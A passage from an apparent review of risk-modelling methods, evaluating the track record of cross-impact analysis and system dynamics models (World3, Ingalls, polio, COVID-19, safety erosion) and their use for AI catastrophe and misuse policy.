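A regulator does respond in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). The model has three stocks: computing power, AI capability *F* and safety knowledge *S*. Capability runs from 0, when AI automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. The danger per month is

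[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

The first term is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and the second is the danger of moving on to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of ordinary safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger at a given capability and speed of progress by almost two-thirds.

The regulator sets a ceiling on the monthly danger. When the developer reaches it, the developer must slow down just enough to stay below it and move the spare computing power into safety research, which creates a balancing loop. For the last model in the scenario, safety knowledge must cut the danger 57-fold, which would take at least 17.2 months even if all computing power went to safety. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can stay under the ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

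This loop has no delay because the model assumes that outside assessors know the danger at every moment. In reality, nobody has measured this danger. The scenario's main figures, including a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months at full speed, are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model is best read as a way to work out what those judgements imply.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country and a delay. Suppose two countries agree to pause, and the one that is behind secretly carries on. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep installing chips, so after a year of pausing it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. An analyst who treated the countries' computing power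 as constant would miss this.

The paper also shows how much a model's results can depend on where it stops. With a 24-month pause by both countries, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes developing its AI. The chance is 79% if the other country's development remains dangerous until it finishes too. Adjusting the other parameters can't settle whether the first country to finish could make everyone safe in reality.

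*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers. In the model, they take 18 months to get from the first capability milestone to the last when they compete, and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power they put into research. The rule also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan chose the strength of competition to reproduce the 18 months, so only the 69 months is a result of the model. The paper reports that no strength of competition can reproduce a race shorter than about 13 months. The developers choose their research effort only once, so they cannot slow down after a serious incident halfway through the race.

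The people who process warnings have limited time as well. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates an AI supervisor that receives more reports of problems than it can handle. In an average month, it receives 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. Under the simulation's assumptions, the five expert reports take about as much work to process as the 25 from users.

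A supervisor that prioritises the most serious reports handles more of the experts' concerns and neglects problems that users report. This follows partly from the assumption that the problems experts report are much more damaging on average. Cebrian and colleagues also point out a feedback effect, in which neglect can discourage people from reporting and so distort the supervisor's picture of the risks. The same could happen to the count of confirmed attacks in the running example. If investigators fall behind and victims stop reporting, misuse will appear to fall, and a government that relies on the count might lift a lockdown just as attacks increase.

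## How well cross-impact studies have performed

Analysts have used cross-impact methods since the 1960s, but very little evidence shows whether the results are accurate. Most published trials show only that a method can be carried out and gives plausible results. The few that go further mostly use past events whose outcomes the analysts already knew.

### What success would mean

A cross-impact study could succeed in several ways:

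- Its forecasts match what happens.
- A second panel of experts reaches the same conclusions.
- It finds plausible scenarios that experts had missed.
- The people who use it make better decisions.

A study can meet one of these standards and fail another. Two panels that rely on the same mistaken report may agree and both be wrong. A scenario that experts had missed can be worth preparing for even if it never happens. Accuracy matters most for methods that produce probabilities. CIB doesn't produce them, so its main potential benefit is finding scenarios that people overlook.

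The Brier score rates a probability forecast by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose experts directly give a serious incident a 35% chance, while the matrix built from their other answers gives 20%. If the incident happens, the direct forecast scores 0.42 and the matrix 0.64. If it doesn't, they score 0.12 and 0.04. Settling which approach is better requires averaging scores over many events. For forecasting, the matrix is worth the extra work only if its average score is lower than that of the same experts' direct forecasts.

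### Forecasts that nobody scored

Gordon and Hayward's 1968 computer study included a test on a past decision, the United States' deployment of the Minuteman nuclear missile. According to Schindler, they compiled the list of events from the literature, interviews and their own opinions, then made all the estimates themselves. They already knew that the missile had been deployed, which made it hard to judge how likely that decision had been. Even a perfect match with the actual decision would therefore show only that a matrix can reproduce a known result.

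The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used cross-impact analysis to forecast the future of Rhodesia, as Frank Moritz described in 1978. Two years later the country became independent as Zimbabwe, so the forecast could have been checked. Gordon lists the study in a 1994 review of the method but does not say how the forecast turned out. The review also mentions a French study of events that could affect air traffic at Paris between 1974 and 1990, again without the outcome. The CIA's interest shows that intelligence analysts thought the method was worth trying, but an accurate forecast would be much stronger evidence that it works.

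The largest body of applications comes from Battelle, an American research organisation. Millett reports in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009) that well over 100 projects for companies and governments used Battelle's cross-impact software. Each project had up to 24 drivers with two to four possible states, and experts gave every state a starting probability. In Millett's experience, the probabilities made teams explain their judgements and consider likely scenarios they would otherwise have dismissed as unattractive. These benefits are plausible, but Millett worked on at least 100 of the projects and later ran a company offering similar services. The article also gives no record of accuracy.

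This is a missed opportunity, because testing probabilities takes many forecasts. Suppose a panel gives a 20% chance to events that actually happen 30% of the time. If the true chance were 20%, the share of *n* independent events that happen would have a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/*n*). The gap of ten percentage points is at least two standard deviations only when *n* is 64 or more. A single study rarely has that many events, but an archive of 100 studies would. Events in the same study tend to share causes, so the number needed would be higher.

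### Whether people can supply the numbers

Critics in the 1970s mostly attacked the calculations and the estimates used in them. Norman Dalkey pointed out that judgements about pairs of events can't determine the probability of a whole sequence of events. Johnson found that results became stable after about 50 runs of the simulation, but warned that a statistically significant change in a probability might not matter for policy. Running the simulation more times reduces random variation in the results but doesn't correct errors in the estimates.

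Other researchers replied with new versions of the method. Enzer collected estimates through Delphi surveys and used the spread of the experts' answers to measure uncertainty. Murray Turoff treated the estimates as something like correlations, assumed they were consistent, and let people revise them until they were satisfied with the resulting model. Schindler objected that this assumption can't be checked, and that the method yields only one scenario per set of estimates, with no reason to think that scenario is the most probable.

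Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, reviewed about 150 Delphi studies for RAND, the research organisation where Delphi began, and found considerable evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of lay people. Sackman argued that Delphi forecasts would remain suspect until someone checked them against independent outcomes, and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until then. Sackman admitted that the review suggested, but didn't prove, that most Delphi results were unreliable. The review covered ways of collecting opinions rather than cross-impact matrices, but a matrix filled in by an unreliable Delphi panel will be unreliable too.

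Schindler's 1979 thesis is unusual because it reports a failure in detail. It compares four main versions of cross-impact analysis (Gordon's, Enzer's, Turoff's, and Mitchell and Tydeman's) and tries the last, which seemed to have the firmest basis in probability theory. A study group considered an invented crisis in South Asia and narrowed 29 possible events to six, including a Soviet airlift to Afghanistan and the deployment of an American carrier force.

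The six events form 15 pairs. For each pair, Schindler used the group's answers to calculate the probabilities of eight outcomes, which differ in whether each event happens and which event is decided first. Every pair produced at least one impossible probability, below 0 or above 1, and some values were above 30. The usual correction sets impossible values to zero. In 12 of the 15 pairs, this correction would have erased more than half the values, so Schindler abandoned the planned comparison of policies.

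Schindler then ranked the eight values in each pair and found a symmetrical pattern in seven of the 15 pairs, although chance alone should produce it only 1% of the time. Schindler concludes that people may reason consistently about events without thinking in probabilities. That may be true, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. Schindler chose the pattern after looking at the results. Two of the seven cases count only if one ignores small differences, and another two depend on ties. The 1% figure also assumes that every ranking was equally likely, but the same formulas produced all eight values from a few answers.

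The more convincing result is that this group couldn't supply the numbers the method needed. Another group might do better, because the questions were monotonous and sometimes unclear, and Schindler had little experience running such sessions. Software that warns people about contradictions, like the software McCaslin and colleagues used, should also help. Schindler still considered cross-impact analysis a "developmental methodology".

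Repeat studies with a second human panel are hard to find. The closest substitutes are the comparisons with language models in the Polycrisis Core Model and in Murray and colleagues' cyberattack study, but neither amounts to an independent second panel.

### Did experts miss a coal-heavy future?

The best-known test of CIB concerns climate change. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios in four families, each based on a storyline about how the world might develop up to 2100. According to its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, the set covers the full range of greenhouse gas emissions consistent with those storylines and with the literature on what drives emissions.

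Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used CIB to score the IPCC's four storylines and to search other combinations of the same kinds of assumptions. They found that the storylines differed widely in internal consistency and under-represented one type of highly carbon-intensive development. This doesn't necessarily contradict the IPCC, because a set of scenarios can cover the full range of emissions but include few of the ways the world could reach the upper end.

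Events after 2000 seem at first to support the finding. Sheehan (2008), in *The new global growth path*, described a shift to rapid, coal-heavy growth in developing countries and expected global coal use to rise by nearly 60% over the decade to 2010. The IPCC's marker scenarios, each chosen to illustrate one scenario family, did not capture this shift. An analyst who had used CIB in 1999 and taken its result seriously might have been better prepared.

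But Schweizer and Kriegler published their analysis in 2012, after the coal boom. People who know that growth and coal use have just risen together may rate the link between them as stronger, even if they try not to. The reanalysis therefore has the same weakness as the Minuteman test. A similar problem affects the evidence in the IPCC's favour. *The consistency of the IPCC SRES scenarios consistent with recent literature* finds that the scenarios largely fit data for 1990 to 2000, with exceptions such as population growth in some regions. But the scenarios' developers worked between 1996 and 1999, when most of that decade was over.

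The longer record is less favourable to a coal-heavy future. Sheehan expected carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel to nearly double between 2000 and 2020 under the policies of 2006. By 2019 they had risen by roughly 45%. Policies changed in the meantime, so this doesn't show that the conditional forecast was wrong. *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal* (2017) argues that scenarios with vast future coal burning are "exceptionally unlikely" and result from a systematic error, basing production forecasts on estimates of all the coal in the ground.

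CIB tests only whether a scenario is internally consistent, so a coal-heavy future could pass the test, be neglected by experts and still be improbable. Schweizer and Kriegler's study is good evidence that the method can find consistent scenarios that experts have neglected, but weak evidence that those scenarios are likely.

Lloyd and Schweizer (2013), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, argue that CIB is more objective than intuitive scenario writing, partly because it searches many more combinations. Their argument is philosophical and doesn't test the method's results. CIB can find surprising combinations of the states listed in its matrix, but it can't find an event that nobody listed. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) describes a comparison of 22 scenario studies in which all but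 one of the studies that included surprises had developed their scenarios intuitively rather than formally.

### Better decisions

The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 publications that evaluate scenario methods of all kinds, and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits people often claim. Only one of the publications measured how using scenarios relates to an organisation's performance. It found that companies in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, tended to have higher profits and returns on capital if they used scenarios. The scenarios may have helped, but profitable companies can also more easily spare the time for them.

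Other studies in the review measured what people learned. For example, after scenario workshops, managers at a California water agency understood the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. This is encouraging, though their new views weren't necessarily better. Neither result is specific to cross-impact analysis, so we can't tell whether a matrix would add anything to an ordinary discussion of scenarios.

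### Why these studies are hard to score

Many cross-impact estimates are conditional, and their condition may never be met. The group's estimates in Schindler's thesis applied to an invented crisis that didn't take place, so they can't be checked against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which came six months after Schindler finished the thesis.

Even when some conditions are met, there is only one history to compare the conditional probabilities with. If four of the ten events in a matrix happen, the conditions are met for 36 of its 90 conditional probabilities (4 × 9). But all 36 are about the same ten outcomes, and each accounts for the effect of only one event, although four have happened.

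Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. If a study warns that evaluation will become less thorough and developers respond by testing for longer, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

Another problem with CIB is that a partial match can look more impressive than it is. The running example has two consistent scenarios that differ on all four drivers, so any outcome will match at least one of them on two or more drivers. If all 16 combinations were equally likely, the chance of matching either scenario on three or four drivers would be 10/16, or about 63%. The chance of a complete match would be 2/16, or 12.5%. An analyst should decide how close a match has to be, and work out how often chance would produce it, before looking at the outcome.

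### Checking a finished study

Despite these difficulties, a reader can test how fragile a study's conclusions are. The first four checks below require only the matrix, a computer and some experts' time.

Analysts can test a result by changing each score within the range that a reasonable expert might choose, then changing many at once. If each of the 12 scores in the running example is equally likely to be one point too low, right or one point too high, the dangerous scenario remains consistent in 73% of cases, but without a tie in only 37%. The weak points are racing and misuse, where the scores favour the dangerous state by only one point. Lowering any one of the scores that feed into either by two points makes the scenario inconsistent.

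One way to test a cross-impact study is to have a second panel score the same drivers, using the same definitions, without seeing the first panel's scores. The test should compare the panels' conclusions as well as their scores. In the running example, reversing the score for lockdown's effect on racing removes both consistent scenarios, so two panels could agree on 11 of the 12 scores and still reach different conclusions.

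**Drop a driver.** Remove each driver in turn and see what remains:

| Driver removed | The two consistent scenarios, without that driver |
|---|---|
| Racing | Both remain |
| Evaluation | Neither remains |
| Misuse | Both remain, but lockdown is tied |
| Lockdown | Both remain, but racing is tied |

Removing evaluation, as in the second row, also removes the path by which racing increases misuse, so the result doesn't prove that evaluation is essential. If the experts replace that path with a direct score of +2 from racing to misuse, both scenarios return. An analyst should therefore ask the experts to rescore the remaining links before concluding that a driver is essential.

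Any claims a study makes about likely paths, or about how many starting points end in danger, should hold under several succession rules. If they don't, the analyst should drop them and keep only the list of consistent scenarios, which doesn't depend on the rule.

A cross-impact matrix can be tested on a known past case that the panel didn't use to build it. The panel should see only information from before the case began, and the scores should be fixed before the result is compared with what happened. The matrix should do better than the same experts without it, and better than predicting that nothing will change.

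For AI, a retrospective test could cover the period after the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Asking human experts to ignore what they remember wouldn't be enough. One could instead use a language model whose training data ended before June, although its scores might differ from those of human experts. A cleaner test is to seal a cross-impact matrix today, with observable states and a date for checking them.

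## How well system dynamics models have performed

System dynamics models produce numbers for specific dates, so they should be easier to score than cross-impact matrices. World3, a model of the whole world economy, has the longest record, and both critics and supporters have checked it against data for half a century. Models of narrower problems seem to have done better, although some of the evidence for this comes from the modellers themselves.

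### What World3 claimed

In 1970 Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a loose network of people looking for new approaches to global problems. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* recounts that he sketched a model of the world's economy and environment on the flight home and had a working version, World2, a few weeks later. He described it in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*. A team at MIT then built a larger model, World3, which links population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. The team presented its results in the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, which sold millions of copies.

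In the book's "standard run", which continues the trends of 1900 to 1970, industry and population collapse around the middle of the twenty-first century. As resources run down, industry has to spend more of its capital extracting them. That leaves less for farming and new factories, so output falls, then food, then population.

The team said its graphs showed tendencies, not exact predictions. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) documents many critics' false claim that the team predicted a collapse by 2000. But the team did claim in its book that growth followed by collapse appeared "under all the assumptions we have tested so far". Critics could test that claim immediately by trying other assumptions.

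### Nordhaus's objections

The economist William Nordhaus criticized Forrester's *World Dynamics* in a 1973 paper, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He wrote that "not a single relationship or variable" in the model came from actual data or empirical studies.

In an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), Nordhaus explained that the model assumed population grows faster as people become richer, whereas almost every study had found the opposite. He said that changing this assumption alone gave entirely different results. The model also had no technological progress, and because it had no prices, nobody in it recycled or looked for substitutes when a resource became scarce.

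Forrester replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken one equation out of the model, held everything else constant and compared the result with data in which everything had changed at once. Ugo Bardi, a long-standing defender of the project, writes in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018) that Forrester then ran the whole model and got birth rates that fell with income, roughly as they do in reality. This is a good answer on population, because an equation for one effect shouldn't have to match data that reflect several, but it doesn't answer the objections about technology and prices.

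Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, returned to technology with a model small enough to solve by hand. Output depends on labour, capital, land and resources. Income per head then grows at the rate

*g* = (*h* − 0.2*n* − 0.1*μ*) / 0.8,

where *h* is the rate of technological progress, *n* is population growth and *μ* is the share of the remaining resources used each year. With *n* = 1% and *μ* = 0.5%, income per head grows if technology improves by more than 0.25% a year. Rich countries had managed 1% to 2%.

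The result changes direction at that threshold. Income per head falls by 27% over a century with no progress, but grows to about two and a half times its starting level with 1% progress a year. World3's builders ran many sensitivity tests, such as doubling the stock of resources, but Nordhaus points out that these didn't change the decisive assumption. Changing only a model's numbers can't show whether its conclusion depends on an equation that the modeller left out.

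The small model's result also depends on assuming that other inputs can always replace a scarce one. Nordhaus concedes that decline would follow if industry could not do without some resource, or if pollution built up to a catastrophic level and technology could not reduce it. Economists would therefore be going too far if they called collapse impossible. Data are needed to determine which model is closer to the truth.

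### Checking World3 against data

World3's builders used data up to 1970, so later data provide an independent test. Turner compared three scenarios from *The Limits to Growth* with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted best, with typical errors below 20% for every variable except the death rate. Its total population was close only because birth and death rates both fell faster than in the model, and the two errors cancelled out.

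In *Update to limits to growth* (2020), Herrington tested four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 against newer data for ten variables. A scenario earned a point for each variable it fitted best, and tied scenarios each earned a point.

| Scenario | How it ends | Points | Food per head, compared with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run out | 4 | 15% too low |
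| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 | 14% too low |
| Rapid technological progress | Decline without collapse | 7 | 12% too low |
| Stabilised world | Stable population and welfare | 3 | 10% too low |

The two scenarios with the most points end very differently. Herrington explains that several variables barely differ between scenarios before 2020, so one more year of data could change which scenario scores highest.

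Although the levels in the last column look respectable, food per head was falling at the end of the period in all four scenarios, while in the data it was rising. An earlier version of the model had made a larger error of the same kind. In its 1992 baseline, food per head peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. This error is more serious than a similar one in, say, the literacy rate, because economic decline in World3 reaches the population through food shortage.

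Some of World3's quantities are hard to compare with real-world data. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding Global Systems Today* that the model's measures of non-renewable resources and persistent pollution are hard to check against available data. Turner and Herrington both used carbon dioxide as a stand-in for all kinds of pollution. Industrial output was also hard to interpret. The 1992 book proposed a comfortable world with industrial output of $350 per person, which Nordhaus read as the living standard of Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows, one of the book's authors, replied that the figure meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars. By Nordhaus's calculation, it was still too low by a factor of 11.

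### Fitting the model again

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to adjust up to 35 parameters in World3 to fit about 50 years of data on eight variables. The total error was 18% lower than in the business-as-usual scenario, falling from 0.332 to 0.272, but three of the eight variables, including food and human welfare, fitted worse. In the recalibrated model, industrial output peaks at about the present day and a collapse begins between 2024 and 2030.

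Some of the new values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116, while the time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months. A program that only minimises error will not rule out such values unless it is given constraints, such as a rule that the workforce can't be larger than the working-age population.

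The model also had too many parameters for the data. Turner observes that the historical series are mostly smooth curves, close to a quadratic. A quadratic takes three numbers to describe, so eight such curves provide roughly 24 numbers to set 35 parameters, and many combinations must fit about equally well. Nebel and colleagues found signs of this. When they began the search with twice the usual stock of resources, they got a different set of parameters and a slightly lower error than they could reach from the usual stock. The data therefore can't determine how much of the resource stock is left, even though running out of it causes the collapse.

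The newest calibration, in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026), fits all five parts of World3 at once. It too exposed weaknesses in some of the model's assumptions and in some of the data used as proxies for its variables.

### Why a good fit to growth doesn't confirm a collapse

World3 could match the past perfectly and still be wrong about the collapse, because the mechanisms that cause it had hardly begun to operate by 2000. In the model, industry spends 5% of its capital on extracting resources until nearly half of them are gone. The share then climbs to 60% by the time a quarter remains. Turner estimates that between 76% and 91% of resources remained in 2000. Similarly, pollution shortens lives by 10% once it reaches 40 times its 1970 level, but in 2000 it was only about three times that level.

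Replacing both steep curves with flat lines would barely change the model's output for 1970 to 2000, but neither mechanism could then cause a collapse later. The model's agreement with data from those thirty years is therefore not evidence for one version over the other.

Turner argues that a serious flaw in one part of such a connected model would spread and cause visible errors elsewhere, so the good fit provides "considerable but not complete confirmation" of the collapse. This argument applies only to links that were active during the test, because a flaw in a dormant link has no effect to spread. Even a flaw in an active link can stay hidden, as the errors in birth and death rates did when they cancelled out in the population total.

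Nebel and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, and that readers shouldn't rely on the timing of the peak. Bardi (2025) goes beyond those limits in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, presenting the recalibration under the heading "Staring at the Cliff right in front of us".

World3 changed public debate more than policy, since governments largely ignored its recommendations. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated the model's suitability as a policy tool. The model's record since then supports that judgement, but it doesn't show that growth can continue forever.

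### Three narrower problems

In the 1970s Ingalls Shipbuilding was building destroyers and assault ships for the US Navy at a huge loss. Ingalls blamed the Navy's late design changes and claimed about $500 million. The direct cost of redoing a drawing was easy to prove. The dispute was mainly about the knock-on effects, such as work done out of order, less skilled new staff, and mistakes that other workers found months later.

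*Naval Ship Production* (1980), by the consultant Kenneth Cooper, describes the model that Ingalls used. The modellers first reproduced the history of the two shipbuilding programmes, then removed the Navy's changes and ran the model again. The difference between the runs was the cost of the disruption. In 1978 the Navy settled, and Ingalls gained $447 million.

It is hard to say how much of the settlement Ingalls owed to the model, and the published account comes from someone who worked on the model for Ingalls. Still, the Navy had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, which gave it a stronger motive to look for faults than most models' critics have. Its task was easier than World3's, because it explained past events for which the shipyard had records of hours worked and staff employed.

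In 2007, the question was whether to continue an expensive campaign to eradicate polio or settle for controlling it. Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens modelled transmission and costs over 20 years in *Eradication versus Control for Poliomyelitis*. They estimated that routine vaccination alone would cost over $3.5 billion and lead to about 200,000 cases of paralysis a year in low-income countries. Holding cases to 1,500 a year would cost about $10 billion. Eradication would cost less and lead to fewer cases, if it was technically achievable.

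They also identified a feedback loop that made the decision harder. Successful vaccination makes cases rare, so preventing each further case looks expensive, donors cut back, and the disease returns. Wavering commitment led to higher costs and more cases than steady commitment.

The eradication campaign continued, and India recorded its last case of wild polio in 2011. But the virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, so the campaign has taken much longer than its supporters hoped. Nobody can test the model's comparison of eradication with control, because the world didn't try control. The claim that the model helped keep donors funding the campaign comes largely from the modellers. Still, their case for eradication is fairly strong, because it depends on how polio spreads and how well vaccines work, and researchers had measured both.

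COVID-19 provides the best test of forecasts, because many teams submitted predictions of US deaths to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before the outcomes were known. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan compared them in *Enhancing Long-Term Forecasting* (2022). Long-range forecasts tended to be more accurate if the model represented how the disease spreads and how people react to the epidemic. Resetting the model to current conditions before each forecast also helped.

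The reaction is a balancing loop. When deaths rise, people avoid one another, and when deaths fall, they relax. In a simple invented version, each infected person infects

2.5 / (1 + *D*)

others, where *D* is the number of daily deaths per million people. The epidemic neither grows nor shrinks when this equals 1, which happens at *D* = 1.5. If people react twice as strongly, so that the denominator is 1 + 2*D*, deaths settle at 0.75. A model without this loop predicts one enormous wave. With the loop and a delay in people's reactions, it can produce several smaller waves, as happened in many countries.

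Rahmandad and colleagues then built a small model with these features. Its forecasts were informative up to 20 weeks ahead and about as accurate as the best in the collection. However, they designed it after seeing the waves, so its score is less impressive than a similar score from a team that didn't know waves would occur. The comparison of submitted forecasts is better evidence, but it shows only a correlation, and teams that modelled behaviour may also have been better in other ways.

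### When production pressure erodes safety

None of these three problems resembles the effect of racing on evaluation. The closest comparisons come from studies of organisations in which production pressure weakened safety.

On 9 May 1992 an explosion killed 26 miners at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia. David Cooke's *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (2003) simulated the mine's history. When coal output fell short, managers pushed for production and paid less attention to safety. Conditions became more dangerous, and the disruption created further pressure to catch up. Cooke built the model after a public inquiry had published its explanation of the disaster, so reproducing the disaster doesn't test the model. The paper also doesn't compare Westray with mines that faced the same pressure and didn't explode.

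*Disaster Dynamics* (2002), by Jenny Rudolph and Nelson Repenning, models how a series of small problems can cause a catastrophe. It draws on earlier studies of disasters, including the 1977 collision of two airliners in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. In the model, interruptions build up until someone deals with them. A moderate backlog makes people work harder, but a large one overwhelms them.

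This creates a tipping point. For example, suppose an evaluation team has *B* unresolved findings and resolves 0.5*B*(1 − *B*/40) of them a week. Its rate peaks at five a week, when *B* is 20.

| New findings per week | Backlog settles at | Tipping point | Largest sudden increase the team can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 29 | 18 |
| 4.8 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| More than 5 | Never settles | – | – |

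A 20% rise in routine work more than halves the team's ability to absorb a shock. The usual backlog grows by only five findings, so a manager who watched the average might not worry. Rudolph and Repenning's model explains how such a collapse could happen, but they didn't estimate where the tipping point lies in a real organisation.

Rahmandad and Repenning studied a slower process in *Capability Erosion Dynamics* (2016). They compared two software development groups in similar settings, only one of which lost much of its ability. They attribute the loss to managers looking for the best workload by trial and error, when the benefit of a heavier load appears before the damage.

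Suppose a team tests 20 models a month. Its manager raises the workload by 20%, which increases output to 24, but overwork then reduces the team's ability by 3% a month as experienced people leave and nobody has time to improve the tools. After three months the team still tests 22 models a month, so the change looks like a success. Output is back to 20 after six months and down to 17 after a year. If the manager then restores the old workload, output immediately falls to 14, which makes easing off look like a mistake.

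This study improves on the Westray study by including a group that avoided the problem. But the researchers built their model from those two groups, so they would need other groups to test it. For AI, the study suggests adding evaluators' skill as a stock in the running example. If racing erodes that skill, testing may stay thin long after the race slows down.

Nancy Leveson's work for NASA looked for weaknesses that could lead to a future accident, whereas the Westray study examined a past one. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, NASA planned an authority that would give engineers control over safety requirements independently of the managers responsible for budgets and schedules. In 2005 Leveson and colleagues simulated whether it would last. In some runs the authority kept its influence, but in others it did well at first, then lost influence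 as success bred complacency, and risk rose again. The exercise gave NASA a list of weaknesses to look for. But the model measured risk as an index without real-world units, so nobody could later check whether it was right.

All four studies describe plausible ways for pressure to weaken safety. They support the minus sign on the arrow from racing to evaluation, but can't show how strong the effect is. Researchers chose most of these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often organisations under pressure stay safe.

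### Does building a model together help?

Even a model that forecasts poorly might help the people who build it. In group model building, the people responsible for a problem build the model with a facilitator, often over several meetings. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases in *Group Model Building Effectiveness* (2002). Most reported benefits such as learning, agreement and commitment to a decision, but most had no comparison group, and the assessments often came from the modellers or from participants who had just spent days on the project.

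The evidence has improved since then. *Recent Evidence on the Effectiveness of Group Model Building* (2016), by Scott, Cavana and Cameron, counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, including some controlled experiments. It found some evidence that group model building improves communication and agreement more than ordinary facilitation does. Nobody had compared group model building with other structured methods, so the benefit may come from structuring the discussion rather than from system dynamics.

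Agreement is also a doubtful measure of success, since a group can build a shared mistake into its model and leave more confident than before. Experiments can avoid this problem by measuring performance. In one by Škraba, Kljajić and Borštnar (2007), students chose business strategies, and those who could use a simulator and see the rest of their group's choices did best. But the researchers scored the strategies with the same simulator, so the result shows that practice with a model helps people do well within that model, which may differ from the real world.

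The evidence supports using group model building to help participants, such as a developer, a regulator and an outside tester, find out where they disagree, but it gives little reason to think that doing so will improve their decision.

### What the better cases had in common

| Case | Data | Causal structure | What the results show | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World3 | Poor for resources and pollution | Disputed | Many levels close, direction of food wrong | Public debate |
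| Ingalls | Detailed company records | Well understood | Model reproduced past costs | Legal settlement |
| Polio | Case reports and vaccine studies | Well understood | Main comparison can't be scored | Case for continuing eradication |
| COVID-19 | Frequent death counts | Spread understood, behaviour estimated | Better long-range forecasts with behaviour included | Mainly research |
| Safety in organisations | Inquiries and case studies | Plausible | Models mostly explain known events | Advice to managers |

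Good data helped only when they covered the conditions the model was built for. COVID-19 modellers soon had data on several rises and falls in deaths, whereas World3's modellers had data only on growth. The data on AI risk are closer to World3's. The reinforcing loops in the running example take more than a year to complete a cycle, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, so no data yet show a full cycle.

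Models also performed better when researchers had measured the main links separately, as vaccine trials did for polio. Nobody has separately measured the dangerous AI abilities that testers miss, on which the simulated lockdown mainly depends.

The Ingalls and polio models compared two courses of action, so an error that added the same amount to both would have cancelled out. A modeller of AI risk can also compare options, for example by asking whether longer tests prevent more attacks than a lockdown, which is easier to answer than how many attacks there will be in 2029.

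World3 and the weaker COVID-19 forecasts both did worse because they left out people's responses. The events of 2026 show that AI developers and governments respond to danger, so a model should include those responses. Estimating how strongly they respond is harder, partly because the US government has classified the score that triggers a review.

AI risk is also hard to model because the system itself keeps changing. The polio virus spread in much the same way throughout the years that Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens studied, but a new AI model or a new rule can alter the relationship between testing and misuse within months, so parameters that fit 2025 may be wrong by 2027.

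COVID-19 forecasters found out within weeks whether they were right. Some forecasts about AI could also be checked fairly quickly. For example, a simulation could forecast how many new models will be waiting for outside tests in six months if releases speed up by 25%. Anyone with the testers' records could score that forecast, and the simulation's builders could have a track record within two years. A forecast of how a lockdown will affect AI misuse over three years takes three years to score once, and by then the models, the rules and the attackers' methods will probably all have changed.

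## Using the models to rank interventions

People usually model interacting risks to decide what to do about them. Once the cross-impact matrix is filled in, the quickest way to decide is to calculate which driver has the most influence and intervene there. The common shortcuts for this are row sums, MICMAC and DEMATEL, but all three can rank the wrong driver first, even in an example with only four drivers.

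### Measuring influence

A row sum adds up a driver's direct effects on the other drivers, ignoring the signs:

*rᵢ* = Σⱼ |*xᵢⱼ*|

Here *xᵢⱼ* is the score for the effect of driver *i* on driver *j*. In the running example's matrix, lockdown has scores of +1, +1 and −1, so its row sum of absolute values is 3. Misuse also has 3, while racing and evaluation have 2 each. If frequent misuse causes a public backlash, giving it a score of −2 on high racing, the row sum for misuse rises to 5.

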